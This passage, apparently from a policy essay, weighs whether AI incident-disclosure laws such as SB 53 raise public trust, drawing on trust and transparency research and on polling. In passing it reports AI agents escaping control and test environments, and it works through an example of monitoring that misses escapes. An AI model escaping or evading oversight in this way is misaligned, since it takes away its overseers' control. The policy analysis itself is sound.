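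*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that independent certification could let buyers, regulators and investors act on a developer's claims, as it does in food safety and finance. The proposal is reasonable, but the paper supports it by analogy with other industries and does not test it.

Trust also depends on how much people want to know. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied students in an online course where classmates marked each other's work and an algorithm adjusted the marks. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Giving them still more information reduced their trust again. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally however much was explained. These results may not apply to a developer choosing between a short, clear overview and hundreds of pages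 of test results, because each student was trying to understand a decision about themselves. Someone reading about a model's ability to design pathogens has no such decision to understand, and may want the detail so that an expert can check it.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) in which professors, designers, investment funds and others were trusted less when they admitted to using AI in their work, mainly because people saw their conduct as less legitimate. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked AI or thought it accurate. The experiments tested admissions of AI use, which is no secret at an AI company, so we can't use them to estimate how much trust a developer would lose by admitting that its agents escaped. But the developer might lose trust for the same reason if the public thinks no legitimate company loses control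 of an agent.

*LLM or Human?* also describes research by Rae in which readers who learned that a writer had used AI trusted the text just as much but thought the writer was less qualified. Readers of a safety report could similarly trust the report but think less of the company that wrote it.

Research on government transparency gives mixed results. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) ran similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea and found that transparency had a muted and sometimes negative effect on trust in government. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2017) reviewed studies published between 1990 and 2015 and found that transparency did fairly well at encouraging participation and reducing corruption, but its effect on trust was less clear. Citizens usually have firm opinions of their government before they read its disclosures,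 and they have no direct competitor to compare it with. AI developers do have competitors, and public opinions of them are probably less settled, so disclosures could change those opinions more, in either direction.

### The penalty for candour

A company that discloses honestly will sometimes disclose faults. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control, for example, could make it look worse than a rival with the same record that said nothing.

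In theory, companies shouldn't be able to hide poor safety results by staying silent. If the safest companies publish their results, readers should suspect those that don't, which gives the next safest company a reason to publish too, until only the worst stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this reasoning in a laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld, so withholding bad news benefited those who did it. Repeated feedback made the other players more suspicious. The public rarely gets such feedback about AI, because it seldom learns what a silent developer withheld.

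Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed their use of AI lost less trust than people whom someone else exposed. If admitting an escape lowered public trust in a developer by 5 points and exposure lowered it by 15, the expected loss from staying silent would be 15 points multiplied by the chance of exposure. A company that cares only about trust would then disclose the escape if that chance were above one in three. Whistleblowers, outside investigators and reporters all raise that chance, as Reuters did with its report on the hijacked German website.

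"Trust" can also mean several things, and candour may raise one while lowering another. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI companies by averaging three answers: how far people trust the companies, whether they think the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether they think creators can control all current and future versions of an AI. General trust runs from 1 to 7, and the other two answers score 1 for no, 4 for not sure and 7 for yes. Someone who rates general trust at 4, does not think a developer puts safety over profits (1) and is unsure whether it can control its models (4) would average 3. If the developer honestly reported that a model had escaped, the answer on motives might rise to "not sure" (4) and the answer on control might fall to "no" (1). The average would still be 3, even though the person's views of the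 developer's motives and control had both changed.

To build trust, disclosure must also seem sincere to readers. Companies may lose trust if people suspect them of only pretending to follow ethical guidelines, according to the review *Trust in AI* (2024). A developer that publicises its harmless faults but omits the serious ones may therefore do itself more damage than one that publishes nothing, if people notice the omission.

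### Would a duty on every company remove the penalty?

A legal duty to disclose should help honest companies, because rivals can no longer gain by staying silent without breaking the law. But Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust even when it was mandatory. People disliked the use of AI itself, and the duty didn't change that. Similarly, an escaped agent is likely to worry people whether the developer reports it voluntarily or is legally required to. A duty that applies to every company may therefore make comparisons between them fairer but still lower trust in all of them.

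Comparisons between developers can also be unfair even when all of them report. Suppose that one developer's agents escape 100 times in a year and its monitoring catches 80 of the escapes. Another's agents escape 200 times, but its weaker monitoring catches only 40. If both report everything they know, the second looks twice as safe as the first, although its agents escape twice as often. SB 53 doesn't correct for this difference in monitoring.

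Companies also had no duty to disclose much of what the public learned in 2026. OpenAI faced whatever penalty there was for disclosing the Hugging Face attack, while companies that kept similar incidents private faced none. Developers beyond the reach of American and European law will still be able to avoid that penalty by not disclosing, even if the states widen their definitions.

Confidential reporting is another way to avoid the penalty. A developer can tell the Office of Emergency Services about an incident without telling its customers, and the state's annual report will not name the developer. That should encourage developers to be candid with officials. But if readers learn from the report only that some developers lost control of their models, they can't tell which ones, and suspicion falls on careful companies as well as careless ones.

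### Support for rules is different from trust because of rules

Polls show that people want more openness and outside checks. When Gallup asked 5,835 American adults in spring 2024 which actions by businesses would most reduce their concerns about AI, 57% chose transparency about how businesses use it, and no other choice got more than 34% (*Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), 76% of respondents rated national laws guaranteeing ethical standards as important for increasing trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred assessment by independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to direct testing by the government. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults wanted advanced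 AI to develop slowly under heavy regulation.

These answers are good evidence that disclosure laws are popular, but much weaker evidence that the laws will raise trust, because people are poor at predicting how they will feel after reading something they haven't seen. Someone who asks for transparency may expect reassurance but then read in a system card that the model refused fewer malicious requests than its predecessors.

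Distrust may also be why people want the rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* uses trust to predict support for regulation, the reverse of the governor's claim. If people who distrust AI companies support regulation more, a country could have popular disclosure laws and very little trust even if the laws hadn't failed.

*Trust in AI* reports a more hopeful theory, that the public distrusts AI because no adequate system of rules guarantees that it is trustworthy. According to this theory, an authority that makes organisations take their responsibilities seriously and checks how they interpret them would help. People don't need to understand a drug trial to take a medicine if they trust the regulator that reviewed it. The theory supports Illinois's audits over SB 53, but it depends on people trusting the authority, and two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in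 the federal government's ability to regulate AI.

### When trust ought to fall

If a developer is less careful than people had assumed, an honest disclosure should lower their trust in it. Someone who believed OpenAI's agents always stayed inside their test environments had good reason to reconsider after the summer of 2026. A government that promised its disclosure law would raise trust might see this drop as a failure, even though the law had corrected a mistaken belief.

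Low trust isn't always deserved, though. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* notes that only 27% of Americans considered genetically modified food safe in 2020, although about 88% of American scientists in one survey did. It argues that trust depends less on scientific knowledge than on confidence in the institutions that develop and regulate a technology. If the scientists are right about the food, the public's distrust is misplaced, and publishing more trial data might not change it. There is no comparable consensus that frontier AI is safe, as the November warning from Britain's AI Security Institute showed, so considerable caution seems justified.

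A better sign that disclosure works would be a growing difference in trust between companies that keep their promises and those that don't. Pollsters who ask only about "businesses" or "U.S. companies" can't detect this. If disclosure lowered trust in a careless developer by 20 points and raised trust in a careful one by 5, average trust in the two would fall by 7.5 points, even though people had become better at telling them apart.
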